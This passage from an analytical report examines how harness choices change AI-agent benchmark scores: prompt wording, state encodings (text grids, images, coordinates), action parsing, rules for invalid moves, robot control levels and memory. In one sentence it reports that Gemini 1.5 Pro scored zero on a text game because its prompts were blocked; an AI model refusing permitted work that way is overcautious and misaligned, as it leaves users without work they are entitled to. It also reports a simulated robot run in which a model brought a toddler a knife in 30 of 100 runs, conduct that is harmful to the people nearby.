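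Some of the results suggest that the model did not lack knowledge of these games. A prompt developed on SimpleTak, a board game, raised the win rate at Kuhn poker from 39.1% to 65.0%, while one developed on poker itself raised it to 57.2%. Each figure comes from 50 games, so the difference between the two prompts could easily be chance, but the improvement over the default is less likely to be. There is little to learn about bluffing from a board game where both players see everything, and Xie and colleagues think the benefit comes from more general skills, such as formatting actions, managing turns and planning a few moves ahead.

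### How much of the sensitivity is real?

Some researchers argue that models are less sensitive to prompts than these results suggest. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and found that much of the variation in scores came from rigid scoring methods that rejected correct answers with unexpected wording. When another language model judged the answers instead, scores varied much less and the rankings of models were more consistent across prompts.

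Worked examples can cause the same problem, because they change how a model phrases its reply. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) measured this on classification tasks, using F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. With five worked examples, the original parser couldn't read 76% of the replies from Llama 3.3 70B. A better parser reduced that to 2%. The unreadable replies had lowered the model's F1 by about 0.53, roughly twice the real decline of 0.27, and made it look like the worst model in the study, when it was the best without examples. The real decline was still large, so the parser was only part of the problem.

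Neither study involved agents, but the ReAct experiments clearly show the same problem. GPT-4o scored zero on ALFWorld under every variation of the prompt. Bhambri and colleagues found that it put justifications before its commands, and the harness couldn't interpret the output. They decided not to write a more tolerant parser because the other models hadn't had one. That kept the comparison consistent, but GPT-4o's zero is almost no evidence of whether it could do the household tasks.

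In *MEMO*, GPT-4o-mini won 0.3% of its games of Briscola, a card game, with the default prompt and 30.4% with a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning. In the other four games, the same change moved its win rate by only 3 to 7 percentage points, up in two and down in two. Briscola involves plenty of luck, so the near-zero win rate may be due more to illegal or unreadable moves than to bad play.

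Parsing can't explain everything, though. The newer GPT-4 could evidently produce valid commands, since it completed 70% of the chores when the examples contained no thoughts, but it completed only 26.7% when they contained ReAct's thoughts. A judge model also helps less with agents than with question answering. It can mark an unusually worded answer as correct, but an environment needs an exact command, and a judge can't correct a bad move that the prompt caused.

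The ReAct experiments don't show sensitivity falling with ability, which counts against a second objection, that only weak models are this sensitive. Across the versions that changed only the thoughts or added failures, GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores ranged from 28% to 47% and the newer GPT-4's from 27% to 70%. But all of these models are old by now, and the six in the poker tournament are also well behind the current frontier.

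*MEMO* gives the objection some support in the case of advice. Xie and colleagues gave two other models the prompt and lessons developed with GPT-4o-mini. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which started at about 32%, improved in all three games tested. Grok 4 Fast, which started at about 44%, gained 23 points in a bargaining game but lost 8 in Briscola and 6 in Kuhn poker. Xie and colleagues suspect that borrowed advice interferes with strategies a stronger model already has. The losses are small enough that they might be noise, but the pattern makes sense, because an agent that already plays well has less to gain from advice.

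It is not yet known whether harmless rewording of a prompt still changes the ranking of the strongest models of late 2026. Finding out would require repeating the poker tournament with current models, running each prompt several times, and counting unreadable moves.

### One prompt, several, or the best for each model

The three main ways to compare models are to give them all the same prompt, to average each model's score over several prompts, or to give each model the prompt that suits it best. The ReAct experiments show how much this choice can matter. The table applies each method to the newer GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, using ReAct's original prompt, the version with no thoughts, and the six other versions that changed only the thoughts or added failures.

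| Method | GPT-4 (0613) | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt (ReAct's original) | 26.7% | 56.6% |
| Same prompt (no thoughts) | 70.0% | 43.3% |
| Average of eight prompts | 40.8% | 45.0% |
| Best prompt for each model | 70.0% | 56.6% |

Claude leads GPT-4 by 30 points under one shared prompt and trails it by 27 under another. Their average scores are about equal, but GPT-4 scores higher when each model uses its best prompt.

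A single shared prompt takes little effort and is easy to reproduce. It can still favour one model, although it is often described as the fair option because every model receives identical text. The ReAct prompt, developed with PaLM, happened to suit Claude much better than GPT-4. A short prompt in a plain style probably reduces this risk, but no wording is neutral.

Averaging makes the result depend less on one writer's choices, and Mizrahi and colleagues argued for it in *State of What Art?* (2024). However, it multiplies the cost, and a handful of prompts may not be enough. GPT-4's eight scores have a standard deviation of about 16 points. If a tester drew five prompts at random from a pool that varied this much, the choice of prompts alone would give the average score a standard error of about 7 points. The average also depends on which prompts are in the pool, and including prompts that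 no competent user would write penalises a model for problems users can avoid.

Finding the best prompt for each model comes closest to measuring what the model can do. *MEMO* and lmgame-Bench both optimise their prompts. However, the tester may pick a prompt that scored well by luck. With 60 chores per prompt, the best of eight equally good prompts would look about 9 points better than it really is, if the runs were independent. The tester should therefore choose the prompt on one set of tasks and report the score on another. Each model also needs the same amount of tuning. In *MEMO* the opponents kept their default prompts, so the doubled win rate shows how much optimisation helps against unoptimised opponents. It doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini is better than those opponents.

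Averaging scores over a few sensible prompts seems the best default for comparing models, as long as the tester also publishes each prompt and its score. Readers who care about one prompt, or about the best one, can then look it up. Epoch AI notes that people who run benchmarks often don't report which prompt they used. Testers also need to date their edits to a prompt, even small ones. In July, Epoch AI added to its own prompt for Earthborne Rangers that a human expert had scored 20 out of 21, and in August it made clearer that agents had to discover the objectives themselves.

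## How the state of the world is shown to the model

The instructions usually stay the same for a whole run, but the harness has to encode a new observation at every step. Two encodings of the same state can lead to very different scores. They can also differ in content, because an encoder may omit information or add a conclusion that the model would otherwise have to reach itself.

### One board, four encodings

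Here is a small Sokoban board as a character map, with # for a wall, @ for the player, B for a box, G for the goal and a dot for empty floor:

```
######
#..G.#
#..B.#
#.@..#
######
```

The solution is to move right and then up, which pushes the box onto the goal. A harness could encode the same board in three other ways:

- **Coordinate list:** player (3,2), box (2,3), goal (1,3), walls along rows 0 and 4 and columns 0 and 5, counting from the top left.
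- **Prose:** "You are in a room three squares high and four wide. There is a box one square up and one square right of you. The goal is directly above the box."
- **Image:** the board drawn in coloured tiles.

A person can see from the map that the goal is above the box. A language model receives the map as a single string, in which horizontal neighbours are next to each other but the goal and the box are seven characters apart (six cells and a line break). In a full-size ARC-AGI-3 frame, vertical neighbours are 64 numbers apart. The model has to track positions over that distance to tell whether two cells are in the same column.

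Tokenisation can make a text grid harder for a model to read. Models read text in tokens, which are chunks of one or more characters. A row of six walls might be a single token, while "#..G.#" might split into several that don't line up with the cells. The third column then falls at a different point in each row's tokens. Putting a space or comma between cells usually keeps them in separate tokens, but it makes the grid longer. According to *VISTA*, which tests a harness that shows ARC-AGI-3 games as pictures, a frame takes about 4,000 tokens as text.

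With a coordinate list, the model does arithmetic instead of counting. The box at (2,3) and the goal at (1,3) differ by one row, so they are adjacent. This works well for a few objects on an empty board, but a crowded board produces a long list, which the model has to search to find a way around a wall. Prose can state the useful relations directly, but someone has to choose which ones to include. The description above omits the player's position in the room, which happens not to matter for this puzzle.

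An image preserves the layout and often takes far fewer tokens than text. The default image in *VISTA* takes about 308 tokens, or one for every 13 cells. But the model has to recognise each object and work out its row and column, and it may miss small details.

The same choice arises on a larger scale in robotics. Some systems reduce a scene to a graph of objects and their relations. *ASCII Art Turns LLMs into VLA Controllers* (2026) instead converts the robot's whole view into a fixed-size grid of characters with colour information, which keeps the spatial layout.

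A harness can also save tokens by sending only the cells that changed. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, the independent researcher Harsidak Singh Banwait warns that this can hide effects far from the player. In the ARC-AGI-3 game ls20, stepping on a switch changes an icon on the far side of the screen. A complete list of changes would include the icon's cells, but only as a few coordinates and colours, without the surrounding cells. If the harness sends only the area near the player, the agent doesn't see the change at all. Banwait says that agents then wrongly conclude that their action did nothing, but he doesn't report how often this happens.

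### Text against images

In 2024, Paglieri and colleagues ran seven models on BALROG with text descriptions alone, and again with an image of the current state added. GPT-4o's average progress fell from 32.3% to 22.6% with images, and Llama 3.2 90B's fell from 27.3% to 21.0%. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 32.6% to 35.5%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rose from 21.0% to 25.8%.

The text-only and image averages probably don't cover the same games, because TextWorld has no image version. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored zero on TextWorld because its prompts were blocked. Leaving out that zero would raise its text-only average from 21.0% to 25.2%, which accounts for nearly all of the apparent gain from images.

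This test also can't show how well the models play from images, since the text already described the state. The image may have distracted the models. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) found a similar drop with Qwen3-VL-32B, which solved about 10% of a set of grid puzzles from text alone and 2.8% when it also received pictures. Adding text to images seems to work better. In *Gym-V* (2026), captions improved the training of image-based agents in all four environments tested, including one where the agent made little progress from images alone.

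A cleaner comparison is to show the model the same task either as images or as text. *VisGym* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) did this with four puzzles: a maze, a sliding-block puzzle, a set of patches to reassemble, and an equation to correct by moving a matchstick. GPT-5 did much better with text on most of them, often with three to four times the success rate it had with images. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with text on one puzzle, got worse on another and didn't change significantly on the other two. Two open-weight models struggled with both forms.

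On the matchstick puzzle, by contrast, all four models did substantially better from the image than from the text. The text version builds large digits out of many small characters, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the irregular shapes and spacing made the digits hard to read. The comparison therefore depends on how well the text version is designed.

How accurately a model reads an image also depends on how the image is drawn. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes an experiment by Levental, who sent the same 15-by-15 grids to three families of frontier models as images, drawn either in typed characters or as filled squares. The models transcribed 84–91% of cells correctly from the characters and 60–73% from the squares. Both versions were images, so some of the models' apparent weakness with images may be a weakness with shapes that aren't writing.

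A model that scores low on images may have read them correctly but planned badly. *Lost in the Grid* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) separated seeing from planning by giving seven models the same boards as images and as text. It also included smaller tests of each skill, such as giving the row and column of a marked cell or the result of a single move. The table shows the percentage of boards that four of the models solved when they could send up to three moves per turn.

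| Model | Sokoban, image | Sokoban, text | Maze, image | Maze, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 99.6 | 96.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1 | 84.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 5.8 | 32.4 | 46.7 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 0.4 | 0.4 | 32.0 | 14.2 |

Showing the board as an image or as text made little difference to GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which read the boards accurately and mostly failed at planning. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking located 83% of marked cells in text but only 23% in images. Labelling the rows and columns raised its score on images to 75%. The larger Qwen model could rarely predict the result of a single move, even from text, so reading the board better would not have helped it much. Its equal Sokoban scores with images and text therefore don't show that it read images well.

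Poor planning can make a model's trouble with images look smaller than it is. When Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had to give its whole plan in one reply, images lowered its score by 7.6 percentage points on Sokoban, where it solved few boards with or without them, and by 35.1 points on the easier maze.

Zhang and colleagues then trained only that model's vision module, using board-reading exercises. When the model played Sokoban interactively from images, its success rate rose from 5.8% to 20.4%. On the maze, which was not part of the training, its success rate when it gave its whole plan in one reply rose from 13.8% to 67.1%. This is better evidence of a perception problem than a gap between two scores would be, because training only the vision module improved play.

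GPT-5's large advantage with text in January seems to have mostly disappeared in the strongest models by November, at least on simple, clearly drawn boards. However, the two studies used different tasks, so they don't measure the change directly.

### Maps against descriptions

Text encodings can also differ a lot from each other. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) compared three views of Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers resources and descends through nine floors. The player sees a window of 9 by 11 cells. The game's own text version lists all 99 cells by their offset from the player, with entries such as "-3, -1: tree". The glyph version is a grid with one symbol per cell and a legend. The third view is the ordinary picture.

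GPT-5.6 Sol earned on average 11.4% of the maximum reward with glyphs, 3.7% with pictures and 0.3% with the list. Two other versions of GPT-5.6 also did best with glyphs. Each average comes from only five episodes, but the list's score is surprisingly low for a format that names every object in view.

The layout may not be the only reason, because the glyph version also includes the player's absolute row and column, whereas the list gives only positions relative to the player. The agents in this comparison had a memory module that stores landmarks by row and column, so the glyph version may have made it easier for them to find their way back. The glyph version also leaves out some detail, since it uses the same symbol for grass and paths.

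Creus Castanyer and colleagues also redrew four of BALROG's environments as symbol grids and tested five models on each. Of the 20 average scores, 12 rose, five stayed the same and three fell. All five models improved on Crafter, a simpler relative of Craftax. In the other three environments, seven scores rose and three fell, which could easily happen by chance. The largest gain was GPT-6 Astra's on MiniHack, from 65% to 85%. BALROG's original version of MiniHack already includes a character map, so that gain can't be due simply to having one.

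Models can make spatial mistakes even when the prompt includes a map. In *GVGAI-LLM*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested models on arcade-style games, using a prompt that contained a map made of text characters, a legend, the player's position and the rules in plain English. The models still confused rows with columns, reversed up and down, and treated distant objects in the same row as adjacent.

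Labelling objects with their coordinates barely helped GPT-4o-mini win. Over 25 runs per game, its wins rose from zero to two in Aliens and from zero to one in Escape, and it won none of the other four games with or without coordinates. This is a weak test of whether coordinates help, because a model that almost never wins may be failing for several reasons at once. For example, coordinates could help it find an object but not reach it.

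The choice of symbols can also cause problems. In some of these games, the player's symbol changes from "nokey" to "withkey" when the player picks up a key. Li and colleagues found that a Gemini model treated the new symbol as a different object and acted as if the player had vanished, while o3-mini handled the change correctly. An encoder that kept one symbol for the player and listed the key separately would avoid the problem, but Li and colleagues kept the changing symbols to test whether models could follow them.

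### Is perception the bottleneck in ARC-AGI-3?

Banwait makes the strongest claim about encodings, that perception rather than planning determines how well agents play ARC-AGI-3. In October 2026, he gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in four forms. The human baseline for that level is about ten actions.

| What the model had | Actions used |
|---|---|
| Grid of raw integers | 200–300, without solving the level |
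| Image | 12–24 |
| Image and a description of the level's structure | 12 |
| Image, description and the ability to write code | 6 |

This was one trial on one level. It shows that a model can fail badly with one encoding and succeed with another, but gives little evidence of how often that happens. It's unclear how a single trial produced ranges like 12 to 24. The last row adds a new ability and a new view of the level, so the improvement from 12 actions to six isn't an effect of encoding.

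In a second test, on a harder level, the model used up its budget without solving the level when it was given only screenshots. It solved the level in six actions when the prompt also explained what each object did and how the objects depended on each other. Banwait concludes that the model could already plan and had failed because it misperceived the level. But the explanation also gave the model the rules of the game, and working those out is most of the challenge in ARC-AGI-3. The model's success is therefore weak evidence about whether it had misperceived the level.

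Banwait also built a program that analyses each frame and writes a short briefing for the model. He compared nine ways of presenting the opening frames of two games and graded the model's understanding of each one against a 28-point answer key. A text encoding that described every cell scored 3, and the final briefing scored 25 with about a tenth as many text tokens. He developed the briefing on those same two frames and knew which version he was grading. In full runs on the public games, his agent scored 59.4% without the briefing and 63.5% with it. The four-point gain between two runs could be noise, and it is far smaller than the eightfold improvement on the answer key.

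*VISTA* provides better evidence that the encoding matters. It replaced the number grids in the official ARC-AGI-3 harness with images. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 47.3% on the 25 public games, compared with the 13.3% reported for the original harness.

Length may explain part of that gain. The official harness sends up to seven frames after each action, which could take about 28,000 tokens as text but only about 2,200 as images, so images would leave much more room for earlier turns. In the full VISTA harness, which also lets the model keep notes, look back at old frames and read exact pixel values, number grids and images gave comparable scores, though the model needed slightly more actions with the grids. Number grids therefore seem to be a much more serious handicap in a minimal harness than in a good one.

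GPT-6 Astra's score rose to near-perfect in the harness that preserves its reasoning, which is also evidence against the idea that perception determines the score. A model that couldn't interpret the frames would gain little from keeping its earlier reasoning about them.

The ARC Prize Foundation's analysis of earlier failures also supports this. In the cd82 run described above, Opus 4.7 correctly identified how its actions affected the bucket but never worked out the goal.

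Part of this disagreement is about the word "perception". Banwait's agent lost 72% of its missing points on levels it never finished, and he attributes those losses to "perceptual misinduction" based on his reading of the transcripts. He defines the term as a wrong belief about what an object is or does, which would also cover Opus 4.7's failure to see what the bucket was for. If perception means reading the cells and shapes correctly, the evidence suggests that it limits some agents in some harnesses, but not that it is the main obstacle for the strongest agents.

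### Choosing what to include

An encoder also determines which facts reach the model. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) studied this in a game where 18 GPT-4o agents each chose a route through a small road network 40 times in a row. They could take an upper route, a lower route or a shortcut that used the congested part of both. In equilibrium, where no agent can gain by switching alone, all 18 take the shortcut.

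The agents received their past results in one of eight forms, which varied in three ways. The history was either the full chat or a summary. It included either everyone's choices or only the agent's own, and it gave either the agent's payoff or its regret, meaning how much more the agent would have earned on the best route, given what the others did. The table shows the average number of agents on the shortcut.

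| History and feedback | Everyone's choices | Own choices only |
|---|---|---|
| Full chat, payoff | 4.7 | 8.3 |
| Full chat, regret | 9.9 | 17.5 |
| Summary, payoff | 10.9 | 15.9 |
| Summary, regret | 17.4 | 17.7 |

Human players in an earlier laboratory experiment averaged 14.8. A researcher who used only the first format might conclude that GPT-4o can't find the equilibrium, while one who used only the last might conclude that it finds the equilibrium more reliably than people do.

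Regret helped because it saved the agent a calculation. Suppose eight agents take the upper route, eight take the lower and two take the shortcut. An agent on the upper route gets a payoff of 90. To judge whether that is good, it would have to work out the traffic on each road and discover that the shortcut would have yielded 190. Its regret of 100 gives it the difference directly, although it doesn't identify the better route.

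Leaving information out also brought the agents closer to equilibrium. In every row, fewer agents took the shortcut when they saw everyone's choices, even though they had more of the information needed for the calculation. Goodyear and colleagues suggest that less information about others makes the prompt vary less, which makes behaviour more stable.

Agents can play close to equilibrium in this game and still earn few points. If all 18 agents take the shortcut, each earns 40 points, but if they split evenly between the other two routes, each earns 100. A tester who scored the agents by their earnings would therefore rank the formats in the last row of the table lowest.

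Feedback on failed moves is another optional part of the observation. Wang and colleagues removed messages such as a warning that the agent had hit a wall, so the agent had to work out from the image that nothing had moved. All four models did worse on average across the four tasks tested. Two harnesses that send identical pictures can therefore differ in difficulty if only one reports collisions.

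### When the encoding does part of the task

Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger (2025), in *PARL*, compared a raw state with a decoded one in three simple environments, using GPT-4o. One was Taxi, where the agent picks up a passenger on a five-by-five grid and drives to a destination. The environment packs the whole state into one integer:

state = ((row × 5 + column) × 5 + passenger) × 4 + destination

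If the taxi is at row 2, column 3, the passenger is at location 1 and the destination is location 2, the state is 266. To recover the row and column, the model has to divide by 4, then by 5, then by 5 again, and keep the remainders. In the other version, a script did this arithmetic and wrote the result as a sentence.

The model couldn't reliably locate the taxi from the integer and acted at random. With the sentence, it learned to avoid some penalties but never completed the task. The difference was clearer in Frozen Lake, where the agent must cross a four-by-four grid without falling into holes. With the script, its average reward over five episodes reached the maximum of 1 after 32 episodes, compared with 0.55 after 100 episodes without it.

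The script did some of the work for the model, but few people would call that cheating, since a navigation test isn't meant to measure skill at division. Whether help from an encoder is acceptable depends on what the test is meant to measure. Similarly, lmgame-Bench's module for converting screens into text is reasonable in a test of planning but defeats the purpose of a test of vision.

Encoders differ in how much someone needed to know to write them. The Taxi script required only the environment's documentation. The code behind Banwait's briefing does a small piece of planning, since it searches the grid and reports, for instance, that the agent can reach an object in six steps. It also compares shapes, and found that an icon in the corner of ls20 matches the shape inside the goal box after a rotation and a change of size. Nobody had to solve ls20 to write that code, but the match is an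 important clue to the puzzle. To write the explanation in his second test, someone had to understand the level already.

His briefing also includes guesses about which object is the player, which is the goal and so on, each with a suggested action to test it. On 23 games not used to design the program, it identified the player in six of 14 keyboard games and a gauge of remaining moves in ten of 20. He therefore labels these as guesses in the prompt and keeps them separate from measured facts. Presenting them as facts would often mislead the model, so an encoder that attempts more of the task can also lower the score.

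Testers can measure how much an encoder contributes by running the same model with plain and enriched encodings and publishing both scores. They should also separate what the harness computes from what the agent computes. Several ARC-AGI-3 agents write their own programs to find objects and search for paths in the number grid. Those programs may produce the same facts as Banwait's briefing, but the model had to work out for itself which facts were worth computing.

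## How the model's output becomes an action

A language model returns text, but each step of the loop needs an action. A parser extracts the action from the reply, and the harness or the environment then checks whether the rules allow it. A reply can fail at either stage, and the tester decides how to handle the failure.

### From reply to action

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness* describes an action format in which the model can reply either in free text containing the name of an available action or in JSON containing exactly one action. The click action, ACTION6, also needs whole-number x and y coordinates from 0 to 63. If a JSON reply is invalid, the harness tries again instead of searching the text for an action name.

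Free text can be ambiguous. The reply "ACTION3 rotated the bucket, so I'll use ACTION5" contains two action names. A parser that takes the first would rotate the bucket again, while one that takes the last would pour the paint. Parsing the wrong action is hard to notice because the game still receives a legal move, so the agent seems to play badly. A JSON field that holds one action removes the ambiguity, but the model has to write valid JSON.

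A readable reply can also specify an illegal action, or a legal one that has no effect. A click at x = 70 doesn't fit the format because it is off the grid. A click on an empty cell at x = 7 fits the format and counts as an action, even if nothing happens. The harness stores full replies locally but trims long ones before sending them to ARC Prize's server, so the local copies are better for investigating these errors.

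### What follows an invalid action

When a model outputs an invalid action, the harness can prompt the model again, count the action as a lost turn, substitute a random legal move or end the run. ALFWorld returns the message "Nothing happens" and the agent loses the turn, while some tests of formal planning end the run.

The rule for handling invalid replies can by itself reverse a ranking. Suppose a puzzle needs 20 correct moves in a row, each step has four legal moves, and any wrong move makes the puzzle unsolvable. Agent A always chooses the right move, but 5% of its replies are invalid. Agent B's replies are always valid, but 2% of its moves are wrong, so it solves the puzzle in 0.98²⁰ = 67% of runs under every rule.

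| Rule for invalid replies | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| End the run | 0.95²⁰ = 36% | 67% |
| Make a random legal move | (0.95 + 0.05/4)²⁰ = 47% | 67% |
| Lose the turn, with a budget of 22 turns | 91% | 67% |
| Ask again, up to twice | over 99% | 67% |

Agent A trails by 31 points under the first rule and leads by 33 under the last, although neither agent has changed.

The calculation assumes that invalid replies are independent, but formatting errors often repeat, as they did when GPT-4o scored zero on ALFWorld. When they repeat, asking again helps only if the harness reports what was wrong.

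Asking again seems the best default for unreadable replies, since anyone using the agent for real work would do the same. Free retries for illegal moves are more questionable because the agent can learn from a refusal. In a maze with invisible walls, an agent could map the walls by trying to walk through them, without using up any turns. In either case, the tester should report how often replies were invalid.

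### Levels of action

Robots usually have no list of legal moves, so if the model sends the arm towards a table, the arm may hit it. How easily this happens depends on how much of the movement the model has to specify.

| What the model sends | Example | What the software handles |
|---|---|---|
| Motor forces | A torque for each joint | Nothing |
| Joint positions | An angle for each joint | The forces needed to reach and hold the angles |
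| Hand movements | "Move the gripper 5 cm left" | The joint angles |
| Directions | "Move forward" | Balance and leg movements |
| Skills | "Pick up the cup" | Finding the cup, reaching it and gripping it |

A program can issue commands at any of these levels, so it isn't another level. With a program, the model doesn't have to choose each command separately, and the program can react to sensor readings between model calls.

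*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models at several levels of control. When the models directed the robot's hand themselves, they completed between 0 and 5.5% of simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. In another condition, a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network trained to turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements, proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. Every language model completed substantially more tasks this way, but every pairing did worse than the VLA alone.

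Scores at the higher level therefore depended heavily on when the model let the VLA act without overriding it. Claude Mythos Preview, the best model at directing the hand, did worse with the VLA than the older Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it overrode the VLA's good proposals too often. But on three new tasks that the VLA could not complete by itself, Mythos Preview was the only model to solve a significant share.

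Models can also be too slow to control a robot directly. Balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands per second, while the models could send fewer than one. Berman and colleagues paused the simulator between model calls to remove this handicap, so their results for direct control are an upper bound on real-time performance. Even with the pauses, no model got a humanoid robot to stand up from the floor. These results are from July and already understate current models. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best robot controllers improved more in the three months to November than in the whole year before.

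Higher-level actions don't always make a task easier. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, describes tests of GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot. The model succeeded 25% of the time on the simpler test when it chose from predefined motions using text descriptions, and 90% of the time on a harder test when it controlled the robot from camera images. A fixed set of motions may not include the movement a task needs, but the text descriptions could also have held the model back.

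At the most abstract level, a model's output only describes what it would do. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) compared such descriptions with what five Claude models did when controlling a simulated robot in the same six everyday scenarios. The models' text responses were nearly always safe. When they controlled the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so the rates don't indicate how often such failures would happen in practice.

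### EmbodiedLab: the same experiments at three levels

In *EmbodiedLab*, Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven frontier models control of a simulated robot arm in a laboratory with 35 science experiments. In 30 of them, the agent mostly has to measure something, such as the stiffness of a spring or the concentration of an acid. In the other five, it has to build or tune something, such as a bridge that carries as much weight as possible. The agent gets a goal but no procedure. It has to operate the apparatus, read the instruments through cameras, submit one result and put everything back.

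All the agents wrote code that called an interface at one of three levels:

- T0 provides camera images and accepts joint positions and gripper commands. A solver converts a hand position into joint angles, but doesn't check for collisions.
- T1 adds exact depth measurements, a tool that outlines objects and automatic planning of collision-free movements.
- T2 adds skills for locating, grasping, carrying, placing, pressing, pushing and sliding. Only the four weakest agents received these.

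The table shows success rates in percent, with all 35 tasks weighted equally.

| Model | T0 | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.4 | 51.4 | not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.7 | 42.9 | not tested |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.7 | 28.6 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.6 | 11.4 | 35.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 8.6 | 17.1 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.9 | 2.9 | 11.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.0 | 2.9 | 11.4 |

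The percentages are consistent with two runs per task, or 70 runs per entry, so any single gain from T0 to T1 could be due to chance. DeepSeek's 24-point gain from T1 to T2 is much too large to be due to chance. DeepSeek's T2 score matches GPT-6 Astra's T0 score, so a leaderboard that mixed T0 and T2 scores would show a tie between agents that are 27 points apart on the same interface. Gao and colleagues also extracted the T2 skills from successful runs by GPT and Claude agents, so DeepSeek's T2 score partly reflects solutions from other models' runs.

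T1 probably helped so little because it moves the hand to an object but leaves the agent to control the grip. At T0, slipping grasps, tipped parts and similar contact errors caused 45–62% of failures for the four weakest agents and 19–28% for the other three.

Gao and colleagues then removed the need for physical skill from five of the tasks. For example, the agent could name a part and a destination, and a tool would move the part there without fail. The agent still had to plan the experiment and read the instruments. GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 20% to 90%, DeepSeek's from 0% to 80% and Kimi's from 0% to 70%. Giving the agents written instructions for the experiment instead of the tools made no difference. So the agents mostly knew how to do these tasks but couldn't control the arm well enough to carry them out.

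Agents given both the tools and the instructions scored 80%, 70% and 40%, worse than those given the tools alone. Gao and colleagues suggest that the agents followed the steps without adapting to what was happening, for example by reading a pointer before it had settled. Each figure comes from about ten runs, so the first two drops amount to one run each, and only Kimi's drop, to 40%, is larger.

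### A humanoid robot

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested models on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. The models worked inside coding-agent harnesses, so they could write and run programs to control the robot. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and then attempted ten new scenes, starting each with only the notes, code and skills it had saved during practice.

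GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol. It never failed at playing a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart, and these three tasks account for 30 of its successes. Soft and awkward objects were much harder. Together, the models put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none of them got any laundry into the washing machine.

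Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. This result isn't directly comparable with the one from July, when no model could get the same type of robot to stand up. Standing up from the floor is a different task from walking, and the level of the commands also matters, because steering a robot that keeps its own balance is far easier than coordinating 29 joints.

An agent that saves a working "press this key" function during the practice episodes has built its own higher-level action, which it can use in every later scene. The score therefore reflects how well the agent builds an interface as well as how well it uses one.

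### Does writing code change what the test measures?

Results from Berman and colleagues suggest that the way a model controls a robot affects which ability a test measures. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 wrote Python programs that balanced a four-legged robot about as well as the best Claude models' programs did, but they fell far behind when they had to set the motor forces themselves. If both tests measured the same ability, the gap between models should not depend so much on the interface.

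When a model acts by writing code, the test measures planning and programming more than moment-to-moment control. In Project Fetch, a test with a robot dog, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team on the tasks that people had completed. None of those tasks involved low-level motor control, and the model still struggled to move a ball precisely. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that general-purpose agents are good enough for manipulation tasks that mainly require deliberate planning.

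The level of the available commands still matters when a model acts by writing code, because a program is easier to write when it can call ready-made skills. Researchers from Nvidia and three universities used their CaP-X framework to test twelve frontier models on writing robot programs. According to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks*, even the top models failed without human-designed commands, and none of the twelve matched the reliability of human-written programs in a single attempt.

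*Robotics Harness Optimization* reports that CaP-Agent0, an agent from the same project, scores 68% with a harness that lets it revise its code over several turns and 24% without it. With the harness, the agent can make up to 66 model calls in one trial, so the 68% measures debugging as much as writing a correct program the first time.

In ARC-AGI-3, code mainly affects the action count. RHAE doesn't count tool calls, so an agent can write a simulation of the game, search through thousands of moves and then play only the best sequence. ARC Prize lists the custom tools that GPT-6 Astra builds as one of three notable findings from its replays, and Banwait's single trial with code also used fewer actions. The agent still has to work out the rules before it can simulate them. But the people who set the human baseline presumably had no such program, so a lower action count is weaker evidence that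 the agent understood the game better than they did.

Letting an agent write code makes sense in a test of what it can get done, since a deployed agent can normally write programs. It makes less sense in a test of whether a model can track a board or plan a route unaided. A tester interested in both needs to run the agent with and without code.

A step budget that limits model calls favours agents that write programs over those that send one command at a time, because one program can trigger hundreds of movements. EmbodiedLab avoids this by giving each run a budget of simulated time, which every movement uses up whether it came from a program or a single command.

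## What the agent remembers between steps

A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the only information it has about earlier steps is what the harness puts in the next prompt. An ALFWorld agent that forgets what was in cabinet 1 has to look again. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent uses actions to test what the rules are, so forgetting a result means using more actions to repeat the test.

### Six kinds of memory at step 200

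Suppose an agent playing an ARC-AGI-3 game clicks a grey square at step 15, and a door opens on the other side of the board. At step 90 it works out that the door stays open only while a block rests on the square. At step 200 it faces another door.

| Kind of memory | What the agent has at step 200 | What it has lost |
|---|---|---|
| Raw history | Every action and frame | Nothing, if it all fits |
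| Sliding window | Roughly the last 40 actions and frames | Both discoveries |
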